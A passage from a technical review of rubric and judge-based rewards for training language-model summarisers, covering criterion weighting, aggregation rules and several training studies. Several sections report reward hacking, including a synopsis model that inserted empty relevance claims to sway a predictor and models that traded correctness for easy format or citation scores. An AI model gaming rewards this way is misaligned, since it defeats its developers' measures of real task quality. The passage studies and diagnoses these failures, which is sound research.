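| Summary Q: rating (standardised) | 7 (0) | 8 (+1.0) | 0.30 |

The rewards differ by 0.35, and $\sigma(0.35)$ is 0.59, so the model predicts that people would choose P 59% of the time. With equal weights, Q would get the higher reward, because its lead in conciseness (1.5) is larger than P's lead in faithfulness (1.0). In GRPO only the ratio between the weights matters, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor.

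### How well the fitted models held up

Go and colleagues tested the method with best-of-n. A small model, Flan-T5-Large, wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and three preference models each selected among them. Two were compositional, one using feature scores from GPT-3.5 and the other using scores from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. The third was a standard preference model, Flan-T5-XL trained to output a single score directly.

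To test stability, they fitted each kind of model twice, on separate halves of the data, and used one copy to select responses and the other to rescore them. The two copies of the standard model disagreed more as n grew, while the compositional copies continued to give similar scores. Fourteen weights can fit much less noise than 3 billion parameters, which would explain the difference. The compositional models became consistent with only about 500 training pairs, few enough for people to label by hand.

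In a second test, Go and colleagues used an existing preference model trained on more data, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the training pairs, each method was used to fit a model to those labels, and each fitted model selected the response it scored highest out of n. A model's own score for the selected responses always rises with n, so the test checked whether the gold score rose too. The first two columns of results give the rank correlation between the two scores as n increased. The last two columns use models fitted to the original human preferences, and show how often Claude 2 preferred the model's choice from 16 responses to a random one from the same 16.

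| Preference model | Gold, HH-RLHF | Gold, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 features | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Flan-T5 features | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

On SHP, increasing the number of responses the standard model chose from had almost no consistent relation to the gold score. The GPT-3.5 figures are flattering because cost limited that model to 16 responses per prompt, and the gap between a model's own score and the gold score tends to widen at larger n. Its win rates also come from a single trial, whereas the others are averaged over ten trials and have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.045. Given these errors, the two Flan-T5 models are indistinguishable on SHP but clearly different on HH-RLHF.

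Roughly three quarters of the improvement over the standard model came from asking a general-purpose model a plain question, not from the fitting. When Flan-T5 rated only helpfulness, the win rate on HH-RLHF was already 0.707. Six features gave 0.754 and all 14 gave 0.742, but the standard errors are too large to separate these three results.

There are other reasons for caution about summaries. The candidate responses were often poor, which made them easy to tell apart. For example, when asked what one can create with Java, Flan-T5 once answered "Robots". The final rater was a language model, and nobody trained a policy on the fitted reward.

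### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

The fitted weights also need checking before anyone uses them in a reward. On the same HH-RLHF preferences, readability had a weight of +0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5's. Many of the features overlap, and regression can give one a negative weight to offset another that captures the same quality. A negative weight on readability does no harm when predicting choices between existing texts, but in a reward it would train the policy to write less readable text.

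Length had a positive weight with both sets of ratings, even though the models already had a feature for detail. People comparing chatbot replies may well prefer longer ones, but a summariser trained on that weight would learn to pad its summaries. A developer can avoid both problems by merging overlapping features, requiring positive weights and leaving length out of the fit.

### Other features and other labels

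The researchers chose the 13 features based on their own idea of a good answer. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice. A language model compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. A program then removes near-duplicates, and a second model keeps the features that best help it predict the original texts. GPT-4 rates responses on the remaining features, and the fitting proceeds much as before.

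| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

Accuracy is the share of new human preferences that the model predicts correctly. The discovered features roughly matched the experts' list. The SHP results are more useful for reward design. The model with 50 features predicted preferences best but had the lowest win rate, so predicting choices between existing texts is evidently a different task from picking the best of many new ones. Bravansky and colleagues also found that the most stable model on SHP used only five features.

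*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) fitted ratings instead of preferences. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with an IT help system, including one on overall satisfaction. A small neural network, trained on 741 sets of ratings, then predicted each human rater's scores from the probabilities of those answers. Some of the network's parameters are specific to each rater, because the 24 raters used the 1–4 scale very differently. Its typical error in predicting overall satisfaction was under 0.5 points, about half that of the uncalibrated judge. Calibrating only the judge's answer to the overall question worked poorly, so the other eight answers contained information that the overall answer lacked. Predicted ratings suit DPO with a fixed acceptance score, but the developer must still choose whose ratings to predict.

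Developers can also fit weights with hardly any human comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely and answer harmless ones. A grading model estimated the probability that simple statements about a reply were true, such as that it contains an apology or judgmental language. For each request, another model wrote replies of known quality, for example one ideal refusal, two with deliberate flaws and one with the forbidden content. The researchers then fitted the weights of a linear reward to rank these replies from best to worst. The only hand-labelled data were 518 replies, used to tune the grader's prompts. The trained chatbot scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

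The same method could work for summaries if developers made flawed versions of sound ones by adding false dates and deleting key facts. But the weights would reflect the developers' ranking of errors, which readers might not share. The method also needs a capable grader. Among the models Mu and colleagues tried, accuracy on the hand-labelled replies ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

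### Average, weights, minimum or gate

A weighted sum still lets a high rating on one criterion offset a low rating on another, as in the earlier example of four summaries, where the plain average rewarded D despite its false statements. Taking the lowest of the three ratings instead gives A and B a reward of 0.5 and C and D a reward of 0.25. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D.

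The table compares this with two other rules. One uses invented weights of 0.6 for faithfulness, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for conciseness. The other is a gate, which sets the reward to zero if faithfulness falls below the midpoint of its scale and otherwise keeps the plain average.

| Summary (faithfulness, completeness, conciseness) | Average | Minimum | Invented weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
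| A (5, 3, 4) | +0.58 | +1 | +0.78 | +0.66 |
| B (4, 5, 3) | +0.58 | +1 | +0.24 | +0.66 |
| C (5, 4, 2) | −1.73 | −1 | +0.67 | +0.40 |
| D (2, 5, 5) | +0.58 | −1 | −1.70 | −1.72 |

All three alternatives discourage D. The minimum discourages C just as strongly, because a 2 for wordiness counts the same as a 2 for false statements. Improving any criterion except the weakest doesn't raise the reward, and one misjudged criterion can determine the whole reward. The minimum of three ratings from 1 to 5 can take only five values, so ties become more common.

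*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter gate of this kind. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 out of 1, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles dependencies more gradually, using a graph of which criteria depend on others. For instance, a summary that misidentifies the defendant could then receive less credit for reporting the court's sentence. For summaries, a gate on faithfulness is easier to explain and check than a graph, but it magnifies the judge's errors near the threshold, because a faithful summary mistakenly rated 2 gets no reward.

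Even a plain average of the scores doesn't give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for outputs that meet it and for outputs that don't. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for conciseness but 0.9 and 0.5 for faithfulness, the gains are 0.8 and 0.4, so conciseness has twice the influence under equal weights.

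Equalising the gains made rankings less accurate, even when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do it. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's errors. Weights learned by a small network beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The benchmark's own importance weights helped in four settings, hurt in four and made no difference in two. However, the test favoured equal weights because it defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met.

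Fan and colleagues' own remedy keeps the weights equal but clips scores that fall outside the range between a typical low and a typical high score for each group. They trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with three runs per method. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on probabilities, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

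### Leaving the combination to the judge

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares the single overall verdict mentioned earlier with a weighted sum by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In the weighted sum, each criterion $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The hand-set weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For the overall verdict, the judge read the same criteria with their importance labels and gave a rating from 1 to 10.

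The overall verdict did best. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a judge with no rubric. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels made little difference, changing the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

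This doesn't contradict the finding that three separate ratings of a summary match people's judgments better than one overall rating, because the prompt for that overall rating didn't define quality. The practical drawback of an overall rating is that it hides the weights. If the judge starts giving well-written summaries high ratings despite false statements, nobody can tell from a single number, whereas separate scores would show faithfulness falling.

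### Reward hacking caused by the sum

Two papers from 2026 show that adding up scores can cause reward hacking even when each criterion is reasonable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the medical criteria fixed and changed only how the reward combined them. In the table, coverage is the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness is the score on criteria written by physicians and never used in training. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

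| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall verdict | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help. Replacing the sum did, but even the best of these rewards recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so the sum was only part of the problem. Requiring every criterion to hold at once can also remove the training signal by making rewards identical within a GRPO group. This happened in about two thirds of groups in a variant that merged the whole rubric into one such requirement.

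The weakness was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the summed reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. With the grouped criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward. A developer can run the same check on summaries by deleting the main finding from some, adding a trivial detail to others, and comparing how much the reward changes.

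The effect of a weighted sum depends on the task. On 200 prompts per task, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. These results don't establish how it would affect summaries.

The other paper, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), shows a model improving on easier criteria during training while getting worse on the harder one. The 4-billion-parameter model received equal rewards for correct mathematical answers, correct format and acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. It had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong. Once these filled most of the groups of answers that GRPO compares, few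 correct answers were left to reinforce.

Their experiment on answering questions from supplied passages is closer to summarisation. The reward was the sum of correctness and citation quality. On one of the two datasets, training Llama 3.1 8B raised its citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. A summariser could similarly become more concise but less complete if conciseness were much easier to learn.

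To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to any score that is low, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, correctness reached 65.3 and citation quality 77.0 in the passage experiment. In mathematics, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% for the untrained model. A fixed weighting that gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward reached 45.9%.

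Adaptive weighting gives more weight to criteria that are hard to satisfy, even if readers care little about them. If the list of key facts includes one that the source doesn't contain, as with the Zardari transcript, faithful summaries will keep scoring low on completeness and the method will keep raising the weight on completeness. That would increase the reward for inventing the missing fact. Limiting how far each weight can move from its fitted value would reduce this risk.

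### Overfitted calibration

Calibration can also overfit a small sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, the judge matched the human ratings for those directories exactly 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories, which included the original 15. If it still matched on 12 of those 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

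Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. People rated only the 15 directories used for tuning, and a second model, itself tuned to agree with people, rated the other 39. The source of the ratings therefore changed along with the directories. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

Rewriting a prompt until its scores agree better with human preferences carries a greater risk of overfitting than logistic regression. Regression on three criteria adjusts only three weights, but a developer can change a prompt in any number of ways, including adding rules that happen to suit a few examples. Each additional version tried makes it more likely that the best one agrees well by chance.

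The usual protection against overfitting is to set some human comparisons aside and use them only once, after choosing the rubric, the weights and the combining rule. The comparisons should be split by source document, so that summaries of the same article don't appear on both sides. Measuring an agreement rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent comparisons. As with the noise measurements, the summaries should come from the model about to be trained.

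## Training trials with summarisers

Researchers have to train a summariser on a judge's scores and have its new summaries rated to find out how the training changes it, because tests on existing texts can't show this. If the judge that supplied the reward also rates the new summaries, a higher score mainly confirms that the training algorithm raised the reward.

### Human and machine preferences on Reddit posts

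Lee and colleagues compared human and machine preferences as training data for the same summariser, PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three models in their study. They first fine-tuned it on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model was trained on human choices between summaries, while in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) it was trained on choices made by the much larger PaLM 2 L. Another RLAIF run used PaLM 2 XS as the judge, as did the direct-RLAIF run, which used the judge's ratings as the reward instead of training a reward model.

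Three people then ranked each set of summaries of the same post. The baseline in the table is the summariser before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF vs baseline | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF vs baseline | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF with small judge vs baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct-RLAIF with small judge vs baseline | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF vs RLHF | 50% | 47% |
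| Direct-RLAIF vs RLAIF, both with small judge | 60% | 56% |

The adjustment is needed because training made the summaries longer. They averaged 164 characters after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people may favour a longer summary for its length alone. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted people's choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This cut RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%, and direct-RLAIF's from 74% to 65%. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a longer summary can also win because it contains more of the important information.

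Comparing the 74% and 71% win rates understates direct-RLAIF's advantage, because those two runs used different judges. With the same small judge, direct-RLAIF won 74% of comparisons against the baseline, while ordinary RLAIF won 68%. Direct-RLAIF also won 60% of comparisons between the two. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the judge's information is lost in training a reward model, and because the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

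The small judge did better in training than expected from its 62.7% agreement with human annotators. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the judge chose the same position both times in 56% of cases. They averaged its answers over both orders, so pairs it decided by position got nearly even labels and probably had little effect on the reward model.

The reward models' accuracy also predicted the quality of the resulting summarisers poorly. The reward model trained on human choices predicted new human choices 79.3% of the time and the one trained on PaLM 2 L's choices 74.2%, yet their summarisers tied. A reward model trained on labels from a shorter prompt reached 77.9%, but its summariser did worse than that of the model trained on PaLM 2 L's choices.

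Lee and colleagues also read the summaries to compare their errors. The RLHF summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details where the RLAIF summaries did not, such as an age of 20 for an author who never gave one. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post had asked no such question. These patterns may not be general. When annotators ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which method had produced them, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

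Summarisers trained with RLHF and RLAIF both learned to add stray full stops and spaces at the end of their summaries, possibly as reward hacking. A program removed these before the human evaluation, so the raters did not see them. The fault was harmless and easy to fix, but it shows that a summariser can pick up unintended habits even in a successful run.

These results showed that a judge's preferences can train a summariser about as well as human preferences can, at least for a small model and short posts. They provide little evidence about rubrics, because the direct-RLAIF prompt called for one overall rating and did not define quality.

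### FeedSum with four kinds of score

Song and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring method directly. They took 2,000 documents from each of seven collections, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, and had 13 models summarise every document. After they removed failed cases and documents too long for the judge, about 125,000 summaries remained. Each of the four judge set-ups described earlier scored every remaining summary. They then applied the same pairing rule to each set of scores and used 92,000 pairs per set-up to train Llama3-8B with DPO.

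Two evaluations followed. In the automatic evaluation, Llama3-70B checked sentences and key facts in summaries of 1,400 new documents. In the human evaluation, three annotators did the same kind of checking on 420 summaries, 70 for each of six summarisers. The table gives the average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness from each evaluation, and the separate human score for each of the three measures.

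| Scores used in training | Automatic average | Human average | Faithfulness (human) | Completeness (human) | Conciseness (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.774 | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| One rating, 8B judge | 0.628 | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| One rating, 70B judge | 0.662 | 0.820 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Three ratings, 70B judge | 0.662 | 0.819 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
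| Checks, 70B judge | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| None, larger summariser (70B) | 0.671 | 0.801 | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

The automatic evaluation is too similar to the best training signal to show on its own that the summaries improved. Llama3-70B did the same checks in both, so any mistake it makes consistently would raise the reward and the final score together. Song and colleagues report that the trends held when GPT-4o replaced it, which makes a quirk of Llama3-70B a less likely explanation, but the method of checking was still the same.

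The human evaluation is therefore the more important one, and it confirms the size of the gain. Training on the checks raised the average by 0.103 in the automatic evaluation and 0.105 in the human one. The two evaluations differ slightly on the 8B judge. Training on its scores lowered the automatic average and raised the human one, but faithfulness fell in both. The annotators used the same definitions of quality as the reward. They confirmed that the trained summariser states more key facts and fewer errors per sentence, but they were not asked which summary they would rather read.

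Using three ratings instead of one had improved the judge's agreement with people, but it made no difference to the trained summariser. Song and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, because with either kind of rating most of the rejected summaries came from the three older models. With the checks, many also came from modern models, which gave the policy more relevant mistakes to learn from.

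The results with the 8B judge also seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a small judge to train a summariser that people clearly preferred to the baseline. The studies differ in at least two ways. Lee and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities, whereas Llama3-8B gave whole-number ratings, mostly 3 or 4. Their baseline had also learned only by imitating Reddit summaries, while Llama3-8B had already been through general instruction training, so a weak judge had less to improve.

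Song and colleagues also tried other uses of the same scores. Training the model to imitate the best-scoring summary of each document raised the automatic average to only 0.672, and the model began to copy sentences from the source. PPO made the model worse on all three qualities. It needed a separate reward model, and Song and colleagues suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't learn to reproduce the scores accurately enough. This is a reason to be wary of adding a reward model between the judge and the policy, as ordinary RLAIF does.

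With 13,000 pairs, far fewer than the full set, DPO reached 0.707, about three quarters of the total gain. It gained little beyond 46,000 pairs. Training on about 1,000 pairs with human scores gave 0.666, compared with 0.702 for 5,000 pairs scored by the judge. Because the numbers of pairs differ, these two results are not a fair comparison of human and judge scores.

### Training on one quality at a time

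In further runs, Song and colleagues selected pairs by one of the three scores at a time. They also merged the three resulting models by averaging their trained parameters. The table gives the automatic scores and their unweighted average.

| Selected pairs by | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
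| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |
| Merged single-quality models | 0.902 | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.700 |

Each run did best on the quality it trained for. Training for completeness slightly lowered faithfulness and conciseness, and training for conciseness lowered completeness by 9 points. Training for faithfulness raised conciseness by 24 points, perhaps because a summariser that avoids unsupported statements also drops sentences that convey no key fact.

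The summariser trained only for conciseness has the highest plain average of the three scores. It conveys less than half of the key facts, fewer than the untrained model, but its 44-point gain in conciseness more than offsets this in the average. A developer who chose between these models by this average, which also selects the training pairs, would therefore pick one that leaves out more key facts. Choosing by the lowest of the three scores would instead favour the model trained on all three.

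The effect of averaging also appeared with KTO, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad individually instead of in pairs. Its average of 0.730 nearly matched DPO's, but its faithfulness was 0.809, below the untrained model's 0.864, while its conciseness reached 0.788. Song and colleagues think methods of this kind concentrate on the weakest quality, which here was conciseness.

Conciseness also accounts for about two thirds of the gain in automatic scores from training on all three, and more than half of the gain in human scores. This preference for conciseness was hard to undo. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) prompted the released FeedSum summariser to favour completeness, but its summaries still scored higher for conciseness.

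### Ranking by score without reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues wanted one model that could favour either quality on request. Their prompt asks for a complete, a concise or a balanced summary. The training set contains 12,000 examples from FeedSum, and for each document the program collects several existing summaries plus a new one by the model itself. It sorts them by the sum of their completeness and conciseness scores, and training then minimises

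$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j>k} \max\bigl(0,\; s_j - s_k + \lambda\,(j-k)\bigr)$$

where $s_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the summary in rank $k$. The loss for a pair is zero if the better summary is more probable by at least $\lambda$ times the difference in rank. Otherwise, training pushes the two apart. Unlike DPO, this needs no reference copy of the model.

A plain sum doesn't show which quality scored low, so Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty that depends on the request. If the prompt asks for completeness, for example, summaries lose points when they score higher on conciseness than on completeness. Two further terms reward the model for raising the total score of its own summaries and for moving the ratio of the scores in the requested direction.

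Training improved the ranking only modestly. The median correlation between the model's probabilities and the scores rose from 0 to 0.15 for Llama, from −0.02 to 0.22 for Qwen and from −0.03 to 0.09 for Mistral. GPT-4o was the main evaluator of quality, using the same key-fact checks that had produced the training scores. The trained Llama matched the FeedSum summariser on balanced summaries and followed requests much better.

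Liu and colleagues also used a second evaluator, G-Eval+, to check for reward hacking. The trained Llama again scored higher than both the untrained model and the FeedSum summariser. The G-Eval+ scores did not fully confirm that the prompt controlled the balance between completeness and conciseness, since nearly all models still scored lower for completeness than for conciseness when the prompt asked for completeness or balance. Training moved Llama and Qwen closer to what the prompt asked for, though their summaries did not always match it.

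Five annotators then compared 60 pairs of summaries by the trained Llama. The summaries in each pair had the same number of sentences but were written under different requests. On average, the annotators picked the summary whose request put more emphasis on completeness 85% of the time. They saw no summaries by the untrained model, so this result supports the claim about control, but the evidence for a gain in quality comes only from the automatic evaluators.

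### Stage-wise weighting with a single judge

*SAW*, by He, Bi and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the basic method of a rubric, a judge and reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored summaries of Reddit posts from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness, and GRPO was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,560 posts. The paper tested a way of changing the weights on the two scores during training, because a model often masters one criterion first. Its scores on that criterion then barely vary, and the remaining variation may be mostly noise.

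At each step, the program therefore weights a criterion by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its scores in the batch divided by their average. Suppose quality averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and conciseness averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The coefficients are 0.125 and 0.032, so quality gets 80% of the weight. He and colleagues combined this weighting with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that normalises each criterion's scores separately before adding them.

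| Training | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 7.35 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO, stage-wise weights | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO, stage-wise weights | 9.35 | 9.72 |

The same judge, with the same rubric, produced both the rewards and these results. The table shows that GRPO can raise a rubric score by more than two points for conciseness and more than one for quality, and that the new weights raise it further, but not how much better the summaries are. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores 9.35 out of 10 for quality may have become very good at summarising short posts, or it may have learned to write in ways that Gemini overrates. A few hundred comparisons by people or by another judge would have helped to show which.

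When the scores come from a judge, the weighting rule gives extra weight to whichever criterion the judge scores least consistently, because random scoring errors raise the standard deviation just as real differences in quality do. Because the rule works on whole batches, it also counts differences between posts, which GRPO can't use.

### Matching topics across several documents

Other recent trials use the language model for a narrower task than rating. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to summarise sets of related news stories or scientific abstracts. A 7-billion-parameter model lists short topic phrases for each source and for the summary. A second program converts each phrase into a vector representing its meaning and measures how similar the phrases are.

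Coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and its closest match in the summary. Precision is the same in the other direction, from summary topics to source topics. The reward combines the two through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low, and averages the result over the sources. It also includes a length term,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|L - L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

where $L$ is the summary's length in tokens and $L^*$ the target. A summary of the right length earns 1 and one twice as long earns 0.37. In early trials without good control of length, summaries had grown to as much as five times the target.

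Li and colleagues evaluated the results with ROUGE, other measures of similarity to human-written summaries, and votes by GPT-4.1 on 100 examples from each dataset. They ran every vote twice, reversing the order of the summaries the second time. On news, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 79% of cases in one order and 69% in the other. On scientific abstracts, the figures were 57% and 54%, too close to an even split to distinguish from one with 100 examples.

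On news, the combined ROUGE score rose from 14.3 to 20.2, slightly above the 19.9 of an untrained model 14 times as large. Selecting the best of eight untrained summaries by topic score alone gave 15.9. Some of the gain from training may come from length, since the reward pushed summaries towards a target length. Neither these similarity measures nor the reward checks whether a summary states the facts correctly. A summary could name the right two companies in a merger but reverse which one bought the other, and its topics would still match.

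People rated the topic phrases but not the quality of the summaries. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries by the trained models to look for reward hacking and found no excessive repetition of topic words, which would be the crudest way to raise this reward. The models could still have raised it in subtler ways, such as naming topics without reporting anything about them.

### Summaries that help another model

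A reward can also measure how well a second model can use the summary. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write synopses of LinkedIn members from their profiles, searches and job applications. A larger model with fixed weights reads the synopsis and a new job advertisement, then predicts whether the member applied. The reward uses no rubric because the prediction is checked against what the member actually did.

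The trial compared three versions of this reward. The "string-based" version gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The "listwise" version has the predictor rank several jobs and rewards a ranking that matches what the member did. The "logprob-based" version uses the predictor's confidence:

$$R = (2y-1)\,\bigl(\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not, so the reward is positive for confidence in the right answer and negative for confidence in the wrong one. This differs from the yes-or-no scores described earlier, in which the judge answers whether a summary meets a criterion. The logarithms also change the incentive, because when the probability of a correct "yes" rises from 0.90 to 0.99, this reward more than doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6, while a reward based on the probability itself rises by only a tenth.

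The summariser hacked the logprob-based reward. In one example, the string-based version described a system administrator's skills and the kinds of job the member wanted. The logprob-based version gave little beyond the member's job preferences and claims that the member was highly relevant to any job in three categories, with an "extremely high" relevance score. These claims are useless to a recruiter but can influence the predictor.

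Arora and colleagues attribute the hacking to the summariser's focus on whatever most increased the predictor's confidence, at the expense of subtler information. The limits they placed on the reward may have contributed, because they favour certainty even when it carries no information. The reward could range only from −4 to 6, and members had applied for half of the jobs in the training data. A synopsis that makes the predictor certain of "yes" for every job can therefore receive 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1, while one that leaves it undecided receives 0.

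The reward on new data rose in all three runs, so it did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's o1, used as a separate judge, detected it, and human annotators checked o1's scores and reasons.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-based | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Logprob-based | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Listwise | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

All versions needed length limits, because without them the synopses grew so fast that the researchers stopped the run. One remedy was a penalty that grows with the square of the number of tokens over 150, so a 250-token synopsis loses 0.1 and a 350-token one loses 0.4. The summariser also added unrequested lists of suitable jobs in separate paragraphs, so the researchers gave any synopsis with more than one paragraph a reward of −1.

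Twenty LinkedIn employees rated synopses of themselves, giving average scores of 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for accuracy. They were unusually well placed to spot errors, but they had no synopsis from an untrained summariser for comparison. In a two-week live test, replacing hand-designed features with the synopses raised job applications by 1.2%. This result supports using the synopses to rank jobs, but it doesn't measure how well they read.

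### Rebuilding the source from the summary

*SUMONE* also rewards usefulness to another model, through the reconstruction test and length penalty described earlier. Its 2-billion-parameter summariser trained on about 5,000 histories from search and coding agents. The test hid half of each history's blocks, and a 9-billion-parameter model tried to restore them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash served as the judge.

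The trial includes the most informative comparison between rewards, because the researchers also trained the same model with a judge that rated the summary directly, keeping the data, training budget and length penalty the same. They tested how well an agent using the summaries did web research (DeepSearchQA) and repaired software (SWE-bench Verified), and how well the summaries supported answers about long conversations (LongMemEval-S).

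| Summariser | Web research | Software repairs | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary (full history) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on direct judge ratings | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Direct ratings helped on both agent tasks but made the summaries worse as a record of long conversations. Scores on questions that combine several conversations fell from 0.51 to 0.14, though scores on questions about updated facts rose from 0.24 to 0.71. The judge may have favoured summaries that clearly described the latest state over those that kept older details, but the paper doesn't report what the judge rewarded.

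The reconstruction reward did better on all three tests, and agent costs were about three quarters lower than with the full history. It still depends on a judge, but comparing a restored passage with the original is easier than deciding what makes a good summary. Checks of key facts have the same advantage over ratings. The length penalty also needed tuning. Doubling its weight lowered the web research score to 0.45 and the conversation score to 0.38, because the summariser began to discard useful information.

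These tests have a clear advantage over any judge's opinion because a repair either passes or fails. But a summary for an agent can be a dense list of names, numbers and open tasks, which isn't what people reading about a court case or a meeting need. The result therefore supports using reconstruction to check for lost information more than using it as the complete reward for ordinary summaries.

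### Clinical notes with a separate judge

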